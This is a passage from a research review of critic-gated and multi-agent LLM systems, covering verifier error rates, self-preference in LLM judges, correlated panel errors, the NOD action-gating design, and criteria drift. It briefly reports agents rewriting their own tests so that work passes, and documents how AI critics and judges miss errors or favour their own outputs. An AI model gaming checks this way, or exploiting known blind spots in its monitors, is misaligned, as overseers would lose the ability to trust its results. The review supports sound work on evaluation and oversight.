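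In both Qwen families, models post-trained for reasoning approved more of their own wrong answers than the base models did and gained less from self-checking. However, they were better at checking answers from other model families. The researchers infer that the training strengthens a model's preference for its own way of reasoning.

A simpler cause, the strength of the producer, may explain part of the pattern. When a strong model checks itself, the producer is strong, whereas the cross-family average includes weak producers, whose answers leave more room for improvement. Suppose a critic is equally good with every producer, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.9. If the producer is right half the time, the critic raises precision from 50% to 81.8%, a gain of almost 32 points. If the producer is right 90% of the time, the critic raises precision to 97.6%, a gain of less than 8 points.

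This arithmetic cannot explain why the false-accept rate rose when strong models judged themselves, but the quality of the producer's errors might. An experiment to isolate the effect of model family would have to hold the producer fixed and compare critics of equal ability. Sion and April's software study found that switching providers did not help. It held the producer fixed, but its critics may have differed in ability.

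### Stronger producers make subtler errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired 14 open models and GPT-4o with one another as producers and critics on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. To compare producers fairly, they measured error detection only on problems that every producer got wrong at least once.

As a critic of maths solutions, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger producer. Even if it had approved every correct answer, its approval would have multiplied the odds of correctness by only 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models are related, which may have contributed to the difference, but nearly every critic detected a smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger producers. This agrees with what Rajput and colleagues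 found with gpt-4o-mini.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kinds of errors producers make. Weak producers contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong producers may overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the whole solution reads well. When a separate model examined the solutions, it found fewer superficial errors in those from stronger producers.

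A user may be better off with a stronger producer even if the critic approves a larger share of its wrong answers (α). Suppose a developer replaces a producer that is right 50% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and α rises from 32% to 83%. If the critic approves all correct answers, precision, the share of approved answers that are correct, rises from 76% to 92%. However, the critic's filtering improves accuracy by 26 points with the first producer and by less than two with the second.

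Problem difficulty mainly affected how critics judged correct answers. Critics often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct answer because their own is wrong. In 39.1% of false rejections on a set of hard problems, the critic had made such a mistake.

A stronger critic did not overcome these limits. On problems of medium difficulty, better problem-solvers were better critics, but on hard problems extra ability helped little. With strong producers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each added at most about ten percentage points. These figures come from a system that falls back on the unfiltered answers when the critic rejects all 64 attempts, so they do not show how well one that withholds its answer in that case would perform. The models are now old, so the trend is more useful than the exact rates.

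### Do critics favour their own work?

A critic that approves its own wrong answer may be biased, or it may not know the right answer. To tell these apart, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer, then subtracting how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. Without this comparison, a judge will seem biased on any question it cannot answer.

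Labels saying who produced a piece of work can bias a judge even when the content gives no reason for it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not reveal the source. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they showed no preference for their own. When selections of equal quality were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding the author's identity from a critic has no downside and should remove this effect.

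Preventing judges from scoring their own outputs doesn't remove biases that depend on the text itself. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges on panels with this restriction still favoured outputs from their own model family, in all four families tested. Much of the effect was related to how probable the text was under the judge's model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds self-preference even when judges apply a list of written criteria. On a set of programming tasks, it was stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own. Some self-preference remained when the study compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge, so familiar wording did not account for all of it.

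These experiments measure scores and preferences, so they do not show how many more wrong outputs a biased critic would approve. They do suggest that a critic from the same model family as the producer may score its work too highly, which is a reason to choose a critic from another family, apart from any difference in how many errors it catches.

### Critics with very different error rates

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) collected error rates from 58 studies of checkers that score answers during training. Many of these checkers can compare an answer with a known solution, which a critic of new work cannot do. The table shows three of the results. The first two are for MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

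| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | No false approvals observed |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 2.5 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 |

If half of a producer's answers were correct, the language model in the second row would approve 59% of all answers, and 71% of those would be correct. AceMath would approve 31%, and 97% of those would be correct. AceMath suits a system that can withhold most of its outputs, while the language model may suit one where a wrong answer does little harm. The comparison probably favours AceMath, because researchers made the wrong answers it was tested on by corrupting correct ones, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.

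Rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and small differences in their settings greatly affect how often they do so. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests maths checkers on rewritten answers guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals. The share of rewrites accepted differed by 41 percentage points between configurations. One configuration rejected half of the answers that differed only in features such as spacing, while another rejected 4%. Gupta and Joshi note that the same audit also found false approvals, with one checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

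Language models err more often by approving wrong work than by rejecting correct work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studies models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds that the check was wrong were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was correct. At that ratio, a model that wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers would approve about 53% of wrong ones. Such a critic would look accurate on a test set where most answers are correct. Critics can also approve an answer because of its superficial features, whatever its content.

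### Nine judges and about two votes

If critics from different model families made unrelated errors, a panel of them would be far more reliable than any member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether their errors are unrelated, using nine models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a judgement as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human readers.

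The analysis begins with the correlation φ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same items. With k judges and an average correlation φ̄, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ̄)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. By this formula, adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

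The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was correct on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority vote was correct about 94% of the time. On two other collections of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

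Drawing judges from different families reduced the correlation only slightly. It averaged 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 independent votes. Kohli attributes this to the best judges failing on the same hard items.

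A critic-gated system depends on unanimity more than on majority votes. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 290 of those labels (90.9%) were correct. A system that returned only unanimous labels would therefore have been much more accurate than the majority vote, but it would have withheld about two thirds of its answers. Its error rate would still have been 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Han's model of correlated verdicts describes this kind of shared error, but φ covers correct and wrong items together, so it cannot be substituted for his ρ_v.

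Ambiguity in the sentence pairs is unlikely to be the main cause of the shared errors, because Kohli found nearly the same result, 1.99 votes, on a test where judges pick the better of two responses and the answers are fixed in advance. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, though, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the human readers did not choose. Both tests also ask for a choice among a few options, and judges' errors may overlap less when they review code or long reports.

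Given this finding and Lu and colleagues' results, a critic from another model family is a sensible choice if it is equally capable, because it may be less likely to approve the producer's mistakes. These results do not justify multiplying the two models' error rates as if their errors were independent.

### More recent critics and citations

*HALLMARK*, the test of models that check citations, includes several newer critics, run between May and September 2026. About 54% of its 1,119 main entries contain an error, such as an invented paper or the wrong conference. The table converts its results into the rates used here, leaving out cases where a model answered "uncertain".

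| Critic | Faulty citations approved (α) | Valid citations approved (β) | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 77% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% | 85% | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 84% | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 59% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 3% | 52% | 16 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 catch about the same share of faulty citations, but DeepSeek does so by rejecting 70% of the valid ones. Its approval is therefore weaker evidence that a citation is valid, about a third as strong as Claude's.

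Nearly every model misses certain errors. The hardest to catch are titles that differ from a real one by a word or two and real papers credited to the wrong authors. Catching either requires exact knowledge of the literature, and a critic from another company is no more likely to have memorised a given author list. In the earlier comparison of two models on these entries, both approved 30 faulty citations, about 5% of all the faulty ones. If no critic of this kind could catch those 30, adding more critics could not raise precision above about 95% for a producer that is right half the time.

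The rates in the table can change. Between May and September, the share of valid citations that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected rose from 7% to 15%, although the model's name and the test had not changed. Rewording the prompt changed this share by 10 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. Critics also tended to reject papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of the older valid citations and 76% of the newer ones. A team that measures a critic only once may be relying on outdated rates months later.

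Most of the faulty entries were real citations that had been deliberately altered, not a particular producer's own mistakes. The two rows for GPT-5.1 still allow a comparison of the same model with and without access to outside evidence. Searching bibliographic databases cut its false approvals from 16% to 3%. With search, the model also rejected slightly more valid citations, because it tended to treat a paper's absence from any one database as proof that the paper did not exist. For a system that releases only approved work, the searches more than quadrupled the value of an approval.

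## Experiments on whole systems: critic-gated, single-agent and sub-agent designs compared

Some researchers compare whole systems by keeping the models and tasks fixed, changing the design, and measuring how many tasks each design completes. They do this because a critic's error rates are not enough to work out how much a system gains from the critic. The system may also split the task, pass messages between agents, retry and use more computation, and any of these can help or harm the final result.

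### Five designs on six kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five designs using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

The baseline is a single agent. In the independent design, three agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinator splits the task among three agents, reads their results and can give them more work, for up to five rounds. Of the other two designs, one lets agents debate as equals and the other combines a coordinator with direct messages between agents. The table shows the share of tasks that each of three designs solved, averaged over the models.

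| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

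The coordinator did better than independent agents on five of the six collections, which supports comparing the agents' work before merging it. But it clearly beat the single agent only on financial analysis. Averaged over the six rows, the single agent solved 45.5% of tasks and the coordinated team 43.9%. The last two rows are the least certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks per design, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

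Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. But most of the gain did not depend on checking. Independent agents, which never see one another's work, gained about 20 of the 28 points, leaving about 8 for coordination and checking together.

Splitting the work among agents hurt performance on the Minecraft tasks. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the item. The coordinated team divided this among three agents. One handled the recipe and another the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe takes one step to look up and every agent can see the inventory.

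### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that the designs in which agents' work gets checked, by a coordinator or by other agents in a debate, reduced errors by 22.7% on average (95% confidence interval 20.1% to 25.3%). Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. The measure is

error reduction = (E_single − E_multi) / E_single

where E is the rate of factual errors, as judged by a separate validator for each collection. These errors are not the same as failed tasks. On the success rates in the table, the coordinator raised the average share of failed tasks slightly, from 54.5% to 56.1%. A team can make fewer false statements and still fail more often, for example because it uses up its turns on coordination.

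The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. The current version calls these trace-level factors and explains that they measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in the record of each run. It defines a separate task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and puts this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factors cannot be ratios of this kind, because a single agent already fails more than half of the tasks, which keeps the ratio below 2.

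Even the trace-level amplification factors are weak evidence that checking helps. The factor is lower with a coordinator (4.4) than with independent agents (17.2), but it is 1 for a single agent. When Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that also included features such as the number of messages, the factor had no detectable effect of its own on success. They also used only one value per design across all six collections, and five values cannot separate the effect of amplification from the designs' other differences.

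### A coordinator is not a critic

Like a critic, the coordinator cross-checks work that other agents produced. But it also divides up the task and writes the combined answer, which no other agent approves. Nobody sets acceptance criteria in advance, and the system does not withhold an answer that fails a check. The system is therefore a sub-agent design in which the parent agent checks the other agents' work more closely than usual.

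The kinds of error it reduced fit that description. Omissions of earlier information fell from 15.8–25.2% at baseline to 8.3%, and contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Accumulated numerical errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. A parent that merges several reports can notice missing information or disagreements between reports, but a wrong figure inside one report is harder to notice.

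The coordinator's ability also mattered less than the workers'. On web research tasks, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, the team scored higher when the strong model did the work and the weak one coordinated than when the roles were reversed (21% against 19%, 42% against 37%, and 23% against 18%). These differences are small for 100 tasks, but they don't suggest that teams succeeded because of the coordinator's judgement.

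The study bases its error classification on MAST, Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. MAST groups these failures into faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty verification. A critic directly addresses the last group and may also catch some effects of misalignment. But a critic that applies a faulty specification will approve work the user does not want.

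### A gate in front of consequential actions

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, tested a design with a real gate. Their customer-service system, NOD, has three agents. The Navigator keeps a structured record of what the customer wants, which constraints apply and what remains to be done. The Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. The Director reviews every action that would change something outside the conversation, such as cancelling an order or booking a flight.

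The Director can pass an action, send it back for revision, or abort it if the revised version still looks unsafe. It checks the action against the company's pre-existing policies, the dialogue and the Navigator's record. That record comes from the producers' side, so an error in it could mislead the Director too, unless the dialogue reveals the mistake. No agent reviews NOD's ordinary replies to customers, so only its actions are critic-gated.

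Yang and colleagues used the retail and airline parts of τ²-Bench, a test in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow written policies. In one retail case, the single agent exchanged the camera a customer had ordered for a 4K waterproof one and issued a refund without first asking him to confirm the replacement. They present this as a policy violation.

The Navigator and Operator ran on one of six small open models, and the Director ran on the much stronger GPT-5.1. The table averages results for the four Qwen3 models because the researchers ran every variant on them. "Correct actions" is the share of executed consequential actions that were correct, which is the precision of approved actions.

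| Design | Retail tasks completed | Retail correct actions | Airline tasks completed | Airline correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
| Simple critic (AutoGen) | 40.1% | 78.3% | 38.0% | 85.9% |
| NOD without a Director | 50.0% | 78.1% | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| NOD, Director uses the same small model | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| NOD, Director can revise but not abort | 55.2% | 79.8% | 46.5% | 90.1% |
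| Full NOD | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |

Full NOD's completion rate was higher than the single agent's by about 12 percentage points on retail tasks and about 8 on airline tasks. The paper's headline gains, up to 23.7 points in tasks completed and 25.8 in correct actions, are the largest for any single model and come from the two models that the table leaves out.

The simple critic design hardly improved on the single agent. A solver and a verifier discuss the next action, and a third agent then decides what to do. All three use the same small model, and the verifier has no veto. The design's completion rate was about one percentage point lower than the single agent's on retail tasks and about three points higher on airline tasks.

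### Which parts of NOD help

Much of the improvement in completed tasks came from the Navigator's record. Without the Director, NOD gained almost 9 of the 12 points in retail and 4 of the 8 in airline. The record helped most in long conversations, where a single agent is more likely to lose track of an earlier constraint. It barely changed the share of correct actions, which rose mainly when the Director was added.

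The Director also had to be capable. A Director running on the same small model as the producers did not improve results in retail, although it raised the share of correct airline actions by almost 6 points. GPT-5.1 differs from the Qwen models in both strength and family, so this comparison cannot show which matters. A gain does not require a different model family, however. With GPT-5.1 in all three roles, the system completed 69.3% of retail tasks and 54.0% of airline tasks, compared with 60.8% and 52.0% for GPT-5.1 working alone.

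One variant tested whether access to a stronger model was enough without explicit objections. Where the Director would have asked for a revision, GPT-5.1 instead rewrote the Navigator's record without telling the other agents that anything was wrong. This variant completed 52.9% of retail tasks and 39.2% of airline tasks, compared with 55.2% and 46.5% when the Director could demand a revision. The explicit objection therefore improved completion rates beyond what the stronger model's rewrites achieved, especially in the airline tasks.

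Comparing the last two rows of the table comes close to isolating the effect of the veto. The Director can send an action back in both versions, but it can stop the action for good only in full NOD. In retail, the veto reduced the share of executed actions that were wrong from about one in five to one in eight, while the share of tasks completed fell by less than 2 points. In airline, it raised the share of correct actions by only 1.4 points, while the share of tasks completed fell by almost 3 points. The share of required actions carried out correctly also fell, from 71.9% to 67.6% in retail and from 72.5% to 62.7% in airline.

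These averages hide large differences between producers. For Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the four, the power to abort raised the share of correct retail actions from 68.0% to 85.5%. For Qwen3-14B it changed nothing, and for Qwen3-32B the share of correct airline actions fell from 96.0% to 90.3%. With three runs per task, some of this variation is probably noise.

The Director also usually vetoed an action only after letting at least one mistake through. Of the conversations in which it aborted an action, 93.9% in retail and 71.1% in airline already contained a wrong consequential action. Aborting still kept many conversations from getting worse.

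The Director was better at preventing policy violations than at preventing misreadings of what the customer wanted. Policy violations were the main cause of failure in 20.6% of the single agent's retail conversations and 9.2% of NOD's. In airline conversations, the shares were 31.7% and 10.5%. Misreading what the customer wanted caused 20.7% of the single agent's retail conversations to fail, compared with 10.8% of NOD's, but the airline figures were closer, at 18.5% and 15.2%. GPT-5.1 was both the Director and the model that assigned these labels, so it may have overlooked the same violations in both roles, although 91 of 100 labels matched human judgment in an audit.

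The results also depend on the simulated customer. In the main tests, Qwen3-32B played the customer and often gave short answers that assumed the agent remembered everything. GPT-5.1 repeated important constraints when confirming an action, which helped agents that had lost track of them. With GPT-5.1 as the retail customer and Qwen3-14B as the producer, full NOD's task completion rate was 4.4 points higher than a single agent's, compared with 7.5 points higher in the main tests. The share of correct actions still rose by more than 10 points.

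### Does the gain survive equal spending?

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation. In the older experiments by Huang and colleagues, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than a majority vote over the same number of separate answers.

Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same budget, but other figures in the study contradict this. The single agent could take up to 10 steps, while the three agents under the coordinator could take up to 45 in total (three each in each of five rounds), not counting the coordinator's own. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the coordinated team 27.7. The study also reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the team. Since the two solved almost the same share of tasks, the team must have used about three times as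 many tokens.

If so, the coordinator's overall result is worse than it looks, because it failed to beat a single agent despite using more resources. The gain in financial analysis is also harder to interpret, because a single agent that could search for as long as the whole team might have closed part of the gap.

Yang and colleagues did not equalise compute across designs, but some of their comparisons help separate the effect of NOD's design from that of extra compute. In one baseline, three agents each proposed an action and then voted. This takes several times as many calls as a single agent, yet it completed only 39.7% of retail tasks and 39.2% of airline tasks with the Qwen3 models, so more calls alone do not explain NOD's results. The variant in which GPT-5.1 rewrote the record is a better control because it used the stronger model at the same points. The version with explicit objections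 still did better than this variant.

GPT-5.1 working alone completed 60.8% of retail tasks and 52.0% of airline tasks, more than the small Qwen models averaged with GPT-5.1 as their Director. The gated systems had a slightly higher share of correct actions, 87.4% against 86.6% in retail and 91.5% against 88.7% in airline. A company that can afford GPT-5.1 for every step would complete more tasks by using it as the producer. Small models with a strong Director make sense if calls to GPT-5.1 are expensive, since most turns never reach the Director.

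Neither study compares a critic's veto with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. The all-GPT-5.1 version of NOD is the most likely to keep its gain in such a comparison, because it improves on a strong single agent. But it also rewrites its record at every turn, and the researchers did not run a single GPT-5.1 agent with the same extra tokens.

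### When checking lowers the score

Extra agents help least when a single agent already does well. In the study by Kim and colleagues, gains tended to disappear once a single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks, and this finding held up best in their statistical checks. A simple reason is that fewer errors remain to correct, while coordination takes as much work as before. The threshold is a tendency and doesn't reliably predict the result on a particular task. On command-line tasks, for example, single agents scored well below 45%, and the coordinator still lowered the score.

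The pattern may also differ with newer models. On web research, where the coordinator had not improved scores on average, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%.

A critic can also reduce the share of tasks completed by rejecting too much. When the small model Ministral-3-14B served as its own Director in retail, the share of correct actions rose from 80.8% to 90.6%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 41.5% to 33.9%. With GPT-5.1 as Director, the system completed 54.4% of tasks, even though its share of correct actions was slightly lower, at 89.1%.

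Stricter instructions had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues gave the Director three review policies, from lenient to strict. On retail tasks, each stricter policy raised the share of correct actions and lowered the share of completed tasks. On airline tasks, the middle policy completed the most tasks. A developer therefore has to tune the critic for each kind of work.

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested verification by removing it. They ran five multi-agent designs on mathematics, general questions and code, and deleted the passages in which agents checked earlier reasoning. In debates about code, where about a third of messages contained such passages, accuracy rose by 23% with one model and fell by 9% with another, although the fall was not statistically significant. The rise could mean that verification sometimes distracts agents from a correct answer.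 However, some of the reported effects are too large to be credible. In one design, fewer than 1% of messages about code stated that an answer was unchanged, yet deleting those statements supposedly raised accuracy by 70%.

Chun and Ahmed then required every agent to include reasoning and verification in its messages, and sent a message back up to three times if either was missing. This recovered an average of 4% to 30% of the tasks that had failed both before and after the deletions, depending on the model and subject. But they applied the method only to failed tasks, so they could not observe how often it would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Their check also established only that a message contained verification, not that the verification was right.

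### Accuracy hides what a gate is for

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, the share of all tasks that a system completes correctly. A withheld answer lowers accuracy as much as a wrong one, although the purpose of a gate is to avoid wrong answers. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 requests correctly. The first returns 40 wrong answers, and the second returns 5 wrong answers and hands 35 requests to a human. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, is 60% for the first and 92% for the second.

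Precision alone can also mislead. Yang and colleagues also tested a single GPT-5.1 agent that declined to act when it was unsure. In retail, 96.5% of its consequential actions were correct, a higher share than in any version of NOD, but it completed only 25.4% of tasks. Their study is unusual in reporting both precision and the share of required actions carried out. But these figures describe individual actions, and a conversation with five correct actions and one wrong one still fails the customer. A user would also want to know how many requests the system handled without escalation, and how many of those it got entirely right.

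The accuracy reported in *Critic-Guided Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reasoning for Reliable Mathematical Problem Solving* (Sharif and Rehman, 2026) is the critic's approval rate. Llama 3.1 8B solved school maths problems, and a validator acted as the critic, returning rejected solutions with a critique for up to three rounds. The best version reached a reported accuracy of 93.56%. Its validator passed 1,029 solutions in the first round, 172 in the second and 33 in the third, for a total of 1,234 out of 1,319, which is also 93.56%. If the validator did not know the correct answers, this figure is the share of problems with an approved solution, including any that were wrongly approved. If it did know them, the retries were guided by answers that a critic would not have when checking new work.

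The single-attempt results point to the same problem. With the same producer, problems and settings, the reported accuracy ranged from 72.55% to 80.14% depending on which model served as validator, although changing the validator should not change how many answers are correct.

An experiment to isolate the effect of the veto would compare two versions of a system with the same producer, critic and number of retries. If the critic rejected every draft, one version would return the last draft and the other would withhold it. The researchers would grade the returned outputs against answers the critic never saw, and report precision and coverage separately. The comparison of NOD with and without the power to abort comes closest to this design, but it covers single actions in simulated conversations and cannot show how many customers would have needed help from a human.

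## Experiments on criteria declared in advance

In the tests of NOD, the Director judged actions against company policies that existed before the customer wrote in. Most requests come without such policies, so someone has to write the acceptance criteria, and in a critic-gated system they do so before the work starts. Writing the criteria early can make approval more reliable, but it limits the critic to what the writer understood at the outset.

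### Why write the criteria first

The main reason for declaring criteria in advance is to stop the producer from redefining success, which can happen without dishonesty. Sion and April point out that when an agent works until its tests pass, the tests act as a reward, and far more programs pass a given set of tests than meet the specification. If the agent can also rewrite the tests, it can pass them even more easily.

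Experimenters can redefine success too. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a report on agents that rebuild existing applications, defines four possible outcomes before each run. In one, the agent notices a fault but uses all its attempts on the wrong cause. The author had seen a weaker model do this, and named the outcome in advance so that nobody could later classify it as a "partial" success.

Fixed criteria should also give different critics the same standard, and they make a rejection easier to check. If a critic cites a criterion and the record that supposedly violates it, the producer can show when the critic is mistaken, which it cannot do if the critic merely calls the report poor. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that must declare its criteria and their weights before it scores anything, which leaves a record that a person can audit. The paper also warns against deriving criteria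 from answers that people have already ranked. If the preferred answers happened to be longer, for example, length could become a criterion.

All of this depends on critics applying the criteria they receive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria and leaving the answers unchanged. A judge that follows the criteria should reverse its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and Llama in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that these judges were mostly giving their own opinion of the answers.

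### Criteria drift

The main objection to fixing criteria early is that people often discover what they want by looking at outputs. Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the developer edits them and grades sample outputs with a thumbs up or down. GPT-4 also writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for a grading model, and EvalGen keeps the one that best matches the developer's grades.

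Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Nearly all worked on a program that picks out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

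Grading also showed that some seemingly clear criteria were ambiguous. Participants agreed that the output should contain no hashtags, but one meant that the program should not extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another meant only that it should drop the # sign. Both received the same check, which searched for the # character and suited only the second participant.

Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find their criteria. They doubt more time would solve it, because the participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw.

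A developer who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of error has learned from that error. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The original rule may have been too strict, or the developer may have lowered the standard to suit the producer, which advance criteria should prevent. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody tested whether the later criteria were better and no group had to keep its first ones. It was also a small study of volunteers using one tool.

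Setting the wording of criteria in advance does not ensure that people interpret them as intended. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers against criteria supplied by the researchers confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. Over the first two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria, but their grading did not necessarily become more accurate.

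### Who should write them

Human input seems to help, though the evidence is limited. Before their user study, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria they had chosen themselves, with SPADE, a fully automatic system. On product descriptions based on Amazon reviews, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of good outputs. Passing EvalGen's checks therefore multiplied the odds that a description was good by about 2.3, compared with 1.2 for SPADE's. On information extracted from medical calls, the two systems performed equally well, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The systems also select checks by different methods, so the choice of criteria may not explain the whole difference.

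Language models can make a good criterion worse by elaborating on it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of agents that write research reports, uses criteria written by people. Adding concrete examples to these criteria raised agreement between model judges and human graders by 3% to 4% on yes-or-no verdicts. When a language model expanded the wording instead, agreement fell by 15% to 20%. The paper suggests the expanded wording shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

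A more careful way to edit criteria is to rewrite only those on which critics disagree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five recent models from three providers as judges. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria the judges disagreed on most, without access to human grades. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

On a collection of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The control edits produced almost none of the gain. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the targets Han and Kim had set in advance. Clearer wording can therefore make critics agree more with each other without bringing them closer to what the user wants, and a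 developer who sees only the critics' verdicts would mistake their agreement for evidence that they apply the user's standard.

### Checks that agents write

Yin, Chen and colleagues built *VerifierBench* to find out how well agents turn a request into a program that checks the result. Each agent saw the instructions and the working environment, but not the solutions that its program would later check. The 222 tasks involve calling software tools, changing the state of a system (a customer's booking, for example) and repairing code. The researchers ran each program on several kinds of valid solution, on ordinary mistakes and on deliberate attempts to fool it.

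All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96%) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70%). The table's middle column includes cases where the checker crashed or gave no verdict, so the true false-accept rates may be lower and the multipliers higher.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Valid solutions accepted (β) | Invalid solutions not rejected (α at most) | Approval multiplies the odds by at least |
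|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 5.4% | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 3.7% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 16.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 13.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 17.5% | 1.8 |

Approval from the better checkers is good evidence that work is correct, but requiring it would withhold a third or more of correct work. Averaged over the models, checkers accepted 79% of valid tool calls, but only 40% of valid code repairs and 28% of valid state changes.

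Many of the false rejections came from conditions that the task never imposed. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the instructions allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. In a retail task, another of its checkers had to count a customer's office items, but its keyword list omitted headphones, so it also rejected every valid solution.

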